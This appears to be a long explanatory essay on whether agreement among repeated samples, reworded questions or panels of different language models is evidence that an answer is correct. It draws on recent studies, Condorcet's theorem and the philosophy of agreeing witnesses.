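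Suppose the homeowner asks ten times what the wall holds up and gets ten differently worded replies. A second model compares the replies and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. Six replies mean "nothing", three mean "the floor above" and one means "the roof". These shares (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) give an entropy of about 1.30 bits. A word-for-word comparison would count all ten replies as different and give 3.32 bits, the highest possible entropy for ten samples, even if all ten meant "nothing".

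Unlike the majority share, entropy also depends on how the minority answers are split. If the other four replies had all meant "the floor above", the majority share would still be 60% and the entropy would be 0.97 bits. If those four replies had all meant different things, the entropy would rise to 1.77 bits, even though no alternative to "nothing" would have more than 10% of the replies, compared with 40% in the first case. A higher entropy therefore isn't always a worse sign for the leading answer.

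Farquhar and colleagues designed the score to catch confabulations, their term for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so another sample would probably give a different answer. If all ten samples repeat the same misconception, the entropy is 0, as it is for a well-known fact. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that semantic entropy detected errors better than scores based on the probabilities of individual tokens, and suggests using it as a safety gate for doctors. Such a gate should stop many arbitrary errors but would miss those the model repeats in every sample.

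Paraphrase agreement works much like agreement across samples, except that the wording of the question changes. The user writes, say, nine rewordings, asks the original and each rewording once, and counts how many of the ten answers match the most common one. Because a new wording changes the model's probabilities, this seems like a harder test than repeating the same wording, and we might expect it to be better at identifying correct answers.

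### How well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones

Paraphrase agreement did slightly worse than repeated sampling in *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, August 2026). The paper compared both methods with a new score, cross-contextual consistency (C3), using answers from 16 models on six benchmarks. The models included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models.

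To compute C3, the researchers put a sentence before the unchanged question that fits the topic but has no bearing on the answer. One question gives the number of visitors to Buckingham Palace on two days, 317 and 295, and asks for the difference. The added sentence is "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend." The researchers collect 30 answers to the plain question and 30 to versions with various added sentences. They measure the distance D between the two sets of answers on a scale from 0 to 1, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, and define C3 as 1 − D. A model that answers 22 every time, with or without an added sentence, scores 1, and the score falls if the added sentences change some of its answers.

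They judged each score by its AUROC. Take one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the averages over the 16 models:

| Benchmark | Asking again | Rewording | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| FActScore (facts in long replies) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
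| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| High-school statistics | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |

Rewording came last on all six benchmarks and C3 came first. All three methods did far better than asking the model how confident it was, which had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.54.

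The differences between the rows are much larger than those between the columns. To see what they mean for a user, suppose she only records whether an answer was stable. The AUROC is then 0.5 plus half the gap between how often right answers are stable and how often wrong ones are. Here are two invented cases, one close to the statistics questions and one close to the arithmetic:

| | AUROC 0.58 | AUROC 0.86 |
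|---|---|---|
| Right answers that are stable | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong answers that are stable | 64% | 8% |
| Likelihood ratio of a stable answer | 1.25 | 10 |
| A 60% belief after a stable answer | 65% | 94% |
| A 60% belief after an unstable answer | 45% | 25% |

Asking again would give the user excellent evidence on arithmetic, but would hardly be worth the time on questions like the statistics ones. However, an AUROC doesn't determine how often right and wrong answers are stable. It would also be 0.58 if 20% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones were stable. Stable answers would then be rare, but five times as common among right answers as among wrong ones.

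The chance that a stable answer is right also depends on the model's overall accuracy, and most of the models get most SimpleQA questions wrong. If 15% of a model's answers are right, and 80% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones are stable, the AUROC is 0.79, but a stable answer has only a 39% chance of being right. When read as probabilities of being right, repeated-sampling scores on SimpleQA were off by 39 percentage points on average, and C3 scores were off by 17.

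The two lowest rows are the multiple-choice benchmarks, possibly because wrong answers coincide more easily when there are only a few options. The benchmarks differ in other respects, so this is only a guess, but it fits the hypothesis behind majority voting. If it is right, the homeowner has another reason to ask an open question, such as what the wall holds up. When the model doesn't know, its answers to an open question are more likely to vary across samples than its answers to a question with two options.

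Wu and colleagues also averaged each statistics question's accuracy and C3 over the 16 models and found a cluster of questions with low accuracy and stable answers. They suspect the cause is misconceptions that the models share, perhaps from their training. If so, trying a second model wouldn't help a user much either.

The averages also combine very different results from individual models. On the statistics questions, repeated sampling had an AUROC of 0.739 for GPT-4.1 and 0.784 for the largest Llama model, but only 0.506 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, about the same as guessing. C3 did not outperform repeated sampling for every model either. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it scored 0.549 on these questions, compared with 0.598 for repeated sampling.

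C3 measures how far a model's answers shift when the context changes, but not how widely they spread. A model that divides its answers evenly between two options, with or without the added sentence, should score close to 1, even though asking the same question ten times would show that its answers vary. A careful user would therefore measure both shift and spread.

The added sentences might also have hinted at the right answers. To check, Wu and colleagues counted right answers with and without the sentences on the statistics questions, for the 16 models and ten others. The differences centred on zero for every model, which rules out a general push towards or away from the right answer. The researchers acknowledge that an individual sentence could still have contained a hint.

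### Steady averages and changing answers

Rewording may be a weak test even though models are sensitive to wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions from GSM8K, SimpleQA, TruthfulQA (whose questions invite popular misconceptions) and MATH-500 (a set of harder mathematics problems). The researchers turned off random sampling so that any change in an answer would come from the wording.

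Average accuracy hardly moved. It usually stayed within five percentage points of the accuracy on the original wording and never moved by more than 7.3. The results on individual questions were much less steady. Faghih and colleagues compared the result on the original wording with the most common result over all the wordings. They call the share of questions on which the two differed the mismatch rate. Some examples, all in percent:

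| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, majority over wordings | Mismatch rate | Questions with any disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0 | 93.6 | 3.1 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 38.4 | 13.9 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8 | 16.3 | 19.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9 | 16.9 | 23.1 | 39.2 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, MATH-500 | 58.9 | 54.3 | 23.3 | 27.1 |

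In the fourth row, accuracy did not change even though nearly a quarter of the questions had a different result, because the model lost as many right answers as it gained. Someone who read only the accuracy figures would miss the effect of wording on this model.

On the two factual benchmarks, the researchers marked each answer as right, wrong or not attempted, and counted a mismatch when the marks differed. A change from one wrong answer to another therefore doesn't count, but a change from a wrong answer to "I don't know" does. The smallest Qwen model got essentially nothing right on SimpleQA and still had a mismatch rate of 9%. A user without an answer key can only compare the answers themselves, so she would notice changes between wrong answers that this method misses.

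Right answers change under rewording as well as wrong ones, so a change doesn't prove that an answer was wrong. Faghih and colleagues found many flips in both directions, including right answers that the majority overturned. Each flip of a right answer brings the two rates in the likelihood ratio closer together. If only wrong answers changed, a higher mismatch rate would be better, because it would expose more errors.

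They also report that having a model reword the question before answering improved six of seven models on SimpleQA. It is doubtful that this helps someone who has to rely on the answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of questions, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined far fewer questions. The share of its given answers that were correct fell from 19% to 15%. For GPT-4.1, that share rose from 44% to 45%.

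### When the rewording changes the question

Some of this instability may be the tester's fault, because the questions aren't true paraphrases. For example, the right answer to both "Does this wall hold anything up?" and "Can I take this wall out?" may be no, because a wall that carries no load can still contain pipes and wiring. A homeowner who thought the two questions asked the same thing would expect opposite answers and wrongly count these as conflicting.

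A language model usually writes the paraphrases, and it can change the meaning without anyone noticing. For example, swapping two names in a sentence keeps every word but may reverse what the sentence says. Wu and colleagues think this is one reason paraphrasing did so badly in their comparison.

Faghih and colleagues checked their paraphrases more carefully than most. They had GPT-4.1-mini write the paraphrases and discarded any that shared too many words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then checked whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information as the original, and a separate model checked whether the two implied each other. People also judged about 1,250 pairs and found that 92 to 98% asked the same thing, depending on the benchmark. A stricter check with several judges did not change the conclusions.

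Even a few bad paraphrases can affect the results, however. If 5% of paraphrases change the meaning and every question has five of them, about 23% of questions will have at least one bad paraphrase. One is enough to cause a disagreement, so bad paraphrases may account for some of the disagreement in the last column of the table above. They affect the mismatch rate less, because a single bad paraphrase will rarely change the majority answer. Bad paraphrases alone are therefore unlikely to explain GPT-4.1's 14% mismatch rate on SimpleQA.

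A larger study, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, September 2025), defends its paraphrases less convincingly. Models gave more distinct answers as the researchers added more rewordings, and the researchers took this as a sign that the rewordings had kept their meaning. But bad paraphrases would have produced the same pattern, because the number of distinct answers to a question can't fall when more versions of it are added. The researchers do say that their paraphrases need further checking.

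Unlike these automatic checks, the homeowner knows what she meant to ask. If two wordings get different answers, she can compare the wordings and decide whether they ask the same thing. Sometimes she will find that her original question was ambiguous, which is useful to know before work on the wall begins.

### A stable model and a stable answer

Lunardi and colleagues also tested whether more consistent models are more accurate. They gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, each in its original wording and five paraphrases. On average, a model chose the same option in all six versions for 70 to 85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Consistency correlated strongly with accuracy (0.79) among models with 16 to 150 billion parameters. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, so the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate.

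The researchers suggest that the weakest models are too simple to react to the wording, but six of the models probably chose the same option number every time, whatever the question was. These six have almost the same accuracy as each other on every benchmark, between 22 and 27%, which is about what guessing among four options would give. Unrelated models are unlikely to get such similar scores by chance. The researchers kept the options in a fixed order, so a model that always answers "1" would be perfectly consistent. A user can detect this kind of consistency by shuffling the options, or by asking a similar question that plainly has a different answer.

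The correlation of 0.79 comes from comparing models, with each model on each benchmark as one data point. It means that larger models that change their answers less often also tend to be right more often. It doesn't establish whether a given model's stable answers are right more often than its unstable ones, so a user can't rely on it to decide whether to believe a particular stable answer.

Rewording questions can help a user pick the more accurate of two models without helping her tell which of that model's answers are right. Suppose one model gets 90% of questions right and keeps 95% of its answers when the questions are reworded, while another gets 60% right and keeps 70%. If each model keeps its right and wrong answers equally often, the first model's stable and unstable answers are both right 90% of the time, and the second model's are both right 60% of the time.

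Within each of several weak models, right answers might stay the same more often than wrong ones when a question is reworded, even if the most consistent of those models were the least accurate. The AUROC figures from Wu and colleagues are more useful here because they compare right and wrong answers.

In the same study, Wu and colleagues plot the C3 of 26 models on high-school statistics against their release dates, and describe the newer models as more credible because their scores are higher. The newer models may well be better, but C3 was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on this benchmark than on any other in the study, with an AUROC of just under 0.6 for the 16 main models. A user who switched to a newer model would get steadier answers to statistics questions, but shouldn't treat that steadiness as a check on any one answer.

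There is some evidence that stability becomes more informative as models improve. Within the Llama and Mistral families, C3 generally separated right from wrong answers better for the larger models. If the trend continued, the AUROCs in the table would understate how well a stable answer from a leading model in late 2026 predicts a correct one. This is an extrapolation, because the 16 main models are from earlier generations.

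### Asking about neighbouring facts

Someone who really knows who held an office usually knows other things about the officeholder. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Illusions of Confidence?* to look for differences among perfectly stable answers.

In one experiment, researchers selected 995 questions that a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading material to the prompt, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. Giving the same answer in every sample therefore did not mean that the model would keep that answer when contradicted. For example, it had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian who was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis when several other assistants in the prompt agreed on that name. Some of this switching may be reasonable, since agreement among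 several informed colleagues would normally be evidence.

To distinguish firm answers from fragile ones, Xu and colleagues also asked about an average of nearly eight neighbouring facts per question, such as things the answer presupposes or implies. If the model answers the main question correctly with frequency p₀ and its m neighbours with frequencies p₁ to pₘ, the score is p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m). For example, if the model always answers the main question correctly and its four neighbours have frequencies of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the score is about 0.59. If the model never answers one of the neighbours correctly, the score is zero.

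The researchers took only questions with perfectly stable right answers and compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. Each prompt contained one piece of misleading material, and accuracy fell less than in the earlier tests. When the misleading material came from other assistants, the Qwen model lost 18% of its accuracy on the high-scoring questions and 29% on the low-scoring ones. A version of Qwen trained to reason at length lost 11% and 23%. The other two models showed gaps of a similar size.

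These results show which initially correct answers are likely to remain unchanged after the model sees misleading material. They don't cover wrong answers, and a misconception may be consistent with the model's answers to neighbouring questions. Computing the score also requires the correct answers to all the neighbouring questions.

Related facts are often easier to check than the main one. A historian who can't find a list of the union's past officers can probably find out where a mathematician worked and what he worked on. If the model gets those details wrong, she has some reason to doubt its claim about the office. If it gets them right, she might trust the claim more, but Xu and colleagues did not test whether correct details make the main claim more likely to be correct.

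## When do several matching answers count for more than one?

Suppose the homeowner asks a language model ten times whether the wall is load-bearing, and each time the answer is no. She may have ten pieces of evidence, or one piece repeated ten times. Judges and historians faced this problem with witnesses long before language models existed, and the same reasoning applies to models.

### Agreeing witnesses

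In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis described several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. He argued that their agreement makes the story highly probable, even though none of them deserves much trust alone, because they would rarely hit on the same falsehood by chance.

Suppose a getaway car had one of ten equally likely colours. Two witnesses each independently name the right colour 60% of the time, and when they are wrong, they name each of the other nine equally often. Both name the right colour 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and both name the same wrong colour just under 2% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 / 9). If their answers match, they are right about 95% of the time.

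That figure depends heavily on the details:

| The two witnesses | Chance that a matching answer is right |
|---|---|
| Independent, right 60% of the time, ten colours | 95% |
| Independent, right 60% of the time, ten colours, but 90% of wrong answers name one popular wrong colour | 73% |
| Independent, right 60% of the time, only two colours | 69% |
| Right 60% of the time, but one copies the other | 60% |
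| Independent, but both guess among ten colours | 10% |

Two witnesses who agree on a car's colour provide weaker evidence when mistaken witnesses tend to name the same wrong colour, even if neither copied the other. This could happen if street lamps make blue cars look green. If only two colours are possible, two mistaken witnesses always match. And if both witnesses are guessing, their agreement adds nothing, because neither was credible on their own.

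Agreement can also be a sign of copying, since copies always match and independent witnesses often don't. If a detective thinks there is a 50% chance that the second witness copied the first, a match should raise that to 73%. The colour they agree on then has a 70% chance of being right.

Lewis also hoped that different statements could support each other by fitting together, as a person's memories do. *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and *Against Coherence* (2005), by Erik Olsson, showed that fitting together does not make independent reports more probable if none of them has any credibility on its own. They also showed that even when the witnesses are independent and credible, no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two stories is the more probable one, other things being equal.

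For example, two stories might each contain three statements and have a 10% chance of being entirely true. In story A, there is a 30% chance that exactly one statement is false and a 60% chance that all three are, so its statements tend to be all true or all false. In story B, there is a 10% chance that exactly one is false and an 80% chance that exactly two are. Three independent witnesses each confirm a different statement. If witnesses confirm false statements a tenth as often as true ones, story A has a 77% chance of being entirely true and story B has an 85% chance. If they confirm false statements half as often, the order reverses, with 31% for A and 29% for B. So we can't rank the two stories by how well their parts fit together without knowing how reliable the witnesses are.

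### From witnesses to votes

The Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known result about majorities in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each voter is right more than half the time, independently of the others. The majority is then right more often than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time with five voters and about 98% with 25.

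The theorem also implies that majority voting lowers accuracy when each voter is right less than half the time. If each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and larger groups do even worse. If each voter is right exactly half the time, voting doesn't change accuracy.

Voters who tend to make the same mistakes add less than Condorcet's theorem predicts. Statisticians often express the loss as an effective number of votes. If n votes have an average pairwise correlation of r, the share of correct votes varies about as much as it would with n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. With 25 votes and a correlation of 0.35, the effective number is about 2.7. Adding more votes barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, about 2.9 here.

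The effective number measures how steady the result of a vote is, but not whether the result is right. It also doesn't distinguish between voters who give the same wrong answer and voters who give different wrong answers, and this difference matters when comparing models.

### Why ten samples resemble ten copies

The homeowner's ten answers come from separate conversations, so they are independent draws from the probabilities that the model gives to each answer. Their agreement only shows which answer the model is most likely to give, and that answer could be wrong about whether the wall carries a load. All ten come from one source, and rewording the question doesn't add a second, because every version goes to a model with the same training.

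Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of the agreement on wrong answers this simple picture explains. They measured how strongly samples agreed in sets whose most common answer was wrong. For comparison, they simulated independent votes, using probabilities estimated from other sets of samples for the same question. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, the simulation reproduced 81 to 93% of the observed agreement on multiple-choice science questions and 59 to 78% on competition mathematics. For five open models, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement.

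When a model's samples agree on a wrong answer, the model's tendency to give that answer to that question is usually enough to explain the agreement. The gap in mathematics may reflect differences between the sets of samples, which came from people using their own prompts. When the researchers let the model's tendency vary between sets, the simulation more than closed the gap.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted the self-consistent errors that nine open models (1 to 72 billion parameters) made on science and trivia questions with short, open-ended answers. For each question, they took the model's answer at temperature zero and drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong answer as self-consistent only if all 16 answers meant the same thing.

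Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but their self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. Asking again therefore exposes a smaller share of a larger model's errors. Suppose a small model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and repeats 10 of those errors in every sample, while a large model gets 20 wrong and also repeats 10. If 80% of the small model's right answers are stable and 95% of the large model's are, the likelihood ratio of a stable answer falls from 3.2 to 1.9. A stable answer from the large model is still more likely to be right (88% against 83%), but only because the large model gets more answers right overall. Wu and colleagues saw the opposite trend within two families of models, but they measured stability differently, so it remains unclear whether stability becomes more or less informative as models grow.

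Tan and colleagues also tried to detect the errors. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, about the level of guessing. The low scores were almost inevitable, because they had selected self-consistent errors as those whose answers did not differ.

Methods that don't count repetitions also did worse, which is more worrying. When the researchers asked a model whether its own answer was true, the AUROC was 0.67 to 0.85 on varying errors but 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent ones. A small classifier trained to recognise errors from the model's internal activity did better, at 0.69 to 0.86. Adding the activity of a second model as it read the first model's answer raised the range to 0.79 to 0.93. A second model therefore has some information that the first lacks, although training the classifier requires questions with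 known answers.

Majority voting can correct almost nothing when the model is already strong. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on an American law-school admission exam with 77 questions. GPT-5 got 97.4% right both with one attempt and with a majority vote over five. The leading models made few errors and mostly repeated them in all five samples, though voting corrected two answers for Claude Opus 4. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected only 18 of GPT-5's answers and made no correct answer wrong.

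### When a model agrees with itself on hard questions

Fifty-three students in a graduate computer-science course drew 50 samples for each of a set of hard questions from models in the GPT-4.1 family, for a total of 265,000 samples. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports the results, which Zhang and colleagues reanalysed. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

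For each set of 50 samples, Ding recorded whether the most common answer was right and whether at least 80% of the samples agreed on it. These are the results on GPQA, with likelihood ratios calculated from Ding's percentages:

| Model | Majority right, all questions | At least 80% of samples agree | Majority right when they do | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% | 1.2 |
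| GPT-4.1-mini | 52% | 62% | 64% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, told to reason first | 58% | 59% | 72% | 1.9 |

GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other the most, but their agreement was the weakest evidence of correctness. When at least 40 of its 50 samples matched, the answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Accepting only those answers would have been barely more accurate than accepting every answer.

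The students wrote their own prompts, so the experiment also tested wording to some extent. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong (at least 80% of the samples agreed and at most 30% were right) for every student who tried the question. This result is weaker than it sounds, because only two or three students on average tried each question with each model, and they may have shared code.

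Some of the agreement came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options in 48 of the questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1-mini's for only 35%. Both models chose the last option too rarely, whatever it contained. This is another reason to shuffle the options between samples.

Agreement can still save money by showing when to stop sampling. Ding found that a program that stopped once the answers had settled needed 60% fewer samples on average than one that always drew 50, and made no more errors.

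### When nobody can check the answer

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether voting works better across different models, whose answers might be more independent than repeated samples from one model. The study drew 25 samples per question from each of five open models, which came from three families and ranged from 4 to 235 billion parameters. It counted votes within each model and across all 125 samples, and also tried weighting them in several ways, such as by the model's stated confidence. No method consistently beat a single sample across four sets of yes-or-no questions.

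The clearest comparison with Condorcet's theorem comes from BoolQ, a set of ordinary factual questions. Single samples from the largest model, Qwen3-235B, were right 69.9% of the time. A majority of 25 independent voters with that accuracy would be right about 98% of the time, but the model's majority answer was still right only 69.9% of the time. Majority voting improved GPT-OSS-20B from 74.0% to 79.9%, but with only 100 questions, a gain of that size could be due to chance.

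The other three sets are weaker evidence that correlated errors make voting fail. In one, the models forecast events that happened after their training, and single samples were right 49 to 53% of the time. Independent voters with that accuracy would also gain almost nothing from a vote, so the models had no useful knowledge to combine, like witnesses with no initial credibility in the witness example.

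Another set contained 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions whose makers removed those that leading models could answer. Single samples were right only 10 to 28% of the time. Condorcet's theorem predicts that voting will lower accuracy when voters are usually wrong, even if they are independent.

On the last set, which asks whether everyday scenarios make sense, GPT-OSS-20B scored 62.5% with single samples but only 38.9% with a majority vote. A drop that large requires many nearly tied votes. But the most common answer hardly ever changed when the researchers changed the temperature, which would be unlikely with so many near-ties. Part of the drop may come from how a program read or counted the answers.

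Yes-or-no questions seem to be one of the least favourable settings for voting among different models, because all the models that are wrong give the same answer. In the witness example, reducing the possible colours from ten to two lowered the probability that two matching witnesses are right from 95% to 69%. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, however, call yes-or-no questions the most favourable setting for voting.

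Their conference paper, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, presents the same work under a new title. Its summary suggests that agreement among models may still be a useful warning that a question needs further checking. In Ding's data, disagreement was the better warning, since answers the samples agreed on were right slightly more often than the rest.

### When the minority may know better

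Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested a rule that can overrule a majority. Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed it in 2017 for groups in which only a few people know the answer. Everyone answers a question and predicts how the group will answer. The rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

The standard example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of the group wrongly say yes and expect 95% of the others to do the same. The remaining 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg but that most people will get it wrong, so they predict that 80% will say yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. Only 80% actually say yes, so "no" is more popular than predicted, and the rule correctly picks it.

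This rule only works if some voters know the answer and also know that the others don't. The researchers asked the models what percentage of language models would answer yes, but applying the rule with these predictions produced no consistent gain. The models were much better at predicting the vote than at judging whether it was right. A model that holds a common misconception can predict quite accurately that other models will hold it too.

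On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the rule's pick was right 80% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that surprising popularity can indicate the wrong answer. But reversing a plain majority vote would have done about as well, since the individual models' majorities were wrong on 71 to 91% of these questions. The 80% figure therefore mostly reflects the choice of questions and is weak evidence against the rule.

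### Agreement where no answer is right

Two models that give the same wrong answer to a factual question may have been trained on the same mistaken web page. To test whether models would agree even without facts to draw on, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues wrote 10,000 prompts, each containing a string of 32 random characters, and had the models choose A, B, C or D. Since no choice was correct, neither true nor false information about the strings could explain any agreement.

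Several pairs of models still agreed more often than chance would predict. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa adjusts for how often each model picks each letter, so two models don't score higher just because both pick B often. The highest value was 0.35. If both models picked each letter equally often, they would have made the same choice about 51% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

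The models must have been responding to the strings themselves in similar ways. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute this to similar tendencies the models acquired in training, though the test can't separate the effects of similar design from those of similar training data. The figure of 0.35 is for the most similar pair on meaningless prompts, so it is a poor guide to how much models will agree on real questions or how strongly their errors are correlated in general.

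### A panel of different models

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), a July preprint, reports a more hopeful result about voting between models. Qwen3-235B wrote twelve candidate solutions to each problem, and the paper compared ways of choosing among them. One method took the most common answer. Another had a panel of four models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each solve the problem once without seeing the candidates, then chose the candidate whose answer matched the most panel members' answers.

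The panel's choices were right more often than the most common answers on all seven sets of questions. On 674 olympiad mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 72.6%. On the 2024 AIME it rose from 36.7% to 56.7%, but that is only six more right answers out of 30. On GPQA it rose from 33.3% to 35.9%, which could be chance.

Liu attributes this to error correlation, the degree to which two sources tend to be wrong on the same questions. The average correlation was 0.68 between samples of one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes and 0.47 between models from different families. Under the formula for effective votes, any number of samples from one model would count as at most 1.5 independent votes, while one answer from each of four families would count as 1.7. The advantage of a panel is probably larger than this difference suggests, because models that are wrong on the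 same problem may still give different wrong answers.

The panel may also have done better because its other members are better at mathematics than Qwen. Liu checked this by comparing mixed panels with panels made of repeated samples from a single model, averaging the single-model results over the four models to keep overall ability the same. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the mixed panels were still 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate. On the 2025 AIME and GPQA, the difference almost disappeared, ranging from −0.8 to +3.6 points.

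For someone deciding whether to believe an answer, the most useful results are those for unanimous panels. Liu reports enough to calculate what unanimity was worth:

| Questions | Panel's top answer right | Panel unanimous | Right when unanimous | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96% | 85% | 99.5% | about 10 |
| GPQA | 37% | 13% | 77% | about 6 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge, ten options) | 46% | 48% | 70% | about 3 |

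These ratios are far higher than those for GPT-4.1 agreeing with itself on GPQA. Even so, nearly a quarter of the panel's unanimous answers on GPQA were wrong, and the panel was not unanimous on most GPQA questions.

### Errors that every model shares

No count of votes can reveal an error that the whole panel makes. Liu gives a formula for how often this should happen. It uses four quantities: the number of models M, their average accuracy a, their error correlation ρ, and the probability s that a model gives the most popular wrong answer when it is wrong. With k = 1/ρ − 1, the chance that all M models give the same wrong answer is

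s^M × [(1 − a)k / k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)k + M − 1) / (k + M − 1)].

The factors in brackets together give the chance that every model is wrong, and s^M is the chance that, if so, they all pick the popular wrong answer. The formula assumes that some questions are harder than others for every model, and that the models' errors are correlated because of this shared difficulty.

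If four models are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, all four will be wrong on 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, of questions. With a correlation of 0.5, k is 1 and the formula gives 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.85, so all four are wrong on 19% of questions. If half of wrong answers are the popular one, all four give that answer on 1.2% of questions. If 90% are, they do so on 12.5%. Adding models does little to prevent agreement on a widespread misconception. A fifth model lowers the 1.2% to about 0.5%, but lowers the 12.5% only to 9.9%.

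In Liu's tests, the panel was unanimously wrong on none of the AIME problems, 0.4% of MATH-500, 3% of GPQA and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro. The simple formula predicted 41% for MMLU-Pro because it allows for only one popular wrong answer. A version that allows for several popular wrong answers predicted 15.5%. Using either version requires first measuring the accuracy and the correlation on questions with known answers, and Liu estimates that a few hundred are needed. A user with no answer key for her own questions must still assume that they resemble the ones used for measurement.

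Liu examined the six GPQA questions on which the whole panel was marked wrong. On two of them, the panel's answer was right but written differently from the key. On a third, all four models gave an energy of 1,900 kJ per mole, while the key gave the same quantity per gram. On a fourth, about a particle accelerator, all four made the same assumption and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. Ding also found that the GPQA key seems to be wrong or ambiguous for a few questions. Questions on which several good models disagree with the key are an obvious place to look for mistakes in it. Published rates of shared errors are probably a little too high, because some right answers are counted as errors.

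Liu's results should be treated with caution because they come from a single-author preprint and the scores are strangely low. The panel got 37% of the GPQA questions right, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of its members, got 63% right by majority vote on the 48 GPQA questions in Ding's study. Liu says a program marked the GPQA answers by matching option letters, but the errors listed are numbers and phrases, as if the models had not seen any options. If some answers were marked wrong because they were cut off or misread by the program, these false errors would be more scattered than real ones and make the panel look better. Liu also concedes that when one member is much stronger than the rest, the panel's vote does not beat that member alone. A panel therefore helps most when the user doesn't know which model is best.

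### How often do models make the same mistake?

Published figures for shared errors look contradictory. Tan and colleagues say that models rarely share self-consistent errors, and give a figure of 9.6%. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report that models converged on the same wrong answer for 53% of the MATH problems that several of them got wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study of more than 350 models in which two models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong.

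The studies count different things:

| Study | Starting point | What counts as shared | Answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Every question on which Qwen2.5-14B repeats a wrong answer in all samples | Llama 3.1 70B also repeats that answer consistently | Short, open | 9.6% |
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | Problems that several models get wrong | They converge on one wrong answer | Open, mathematical | 53% |
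| Ding | Questions that GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both get wrong by majority | Same wrong option | Four options | 50–71% |

Most of the difference probably arises because Tan and colleagues include questions that the second model gets right, while the others leave them out. Suppose a first model repeats a wrong answer on each of 100 questions, and a stronger second model gets 60 of them right and 40 wrong. On 20 of those 40, the second model usually gives the same wrong answer as the first, and on 10 of these 20 it does so in every sample. The method of Tan and colleagues counts those 10 out of all 100 questions, so the models share 10% of errors. If we count only the questions that both models get wrong, they share 20 out of 40, or 50%.

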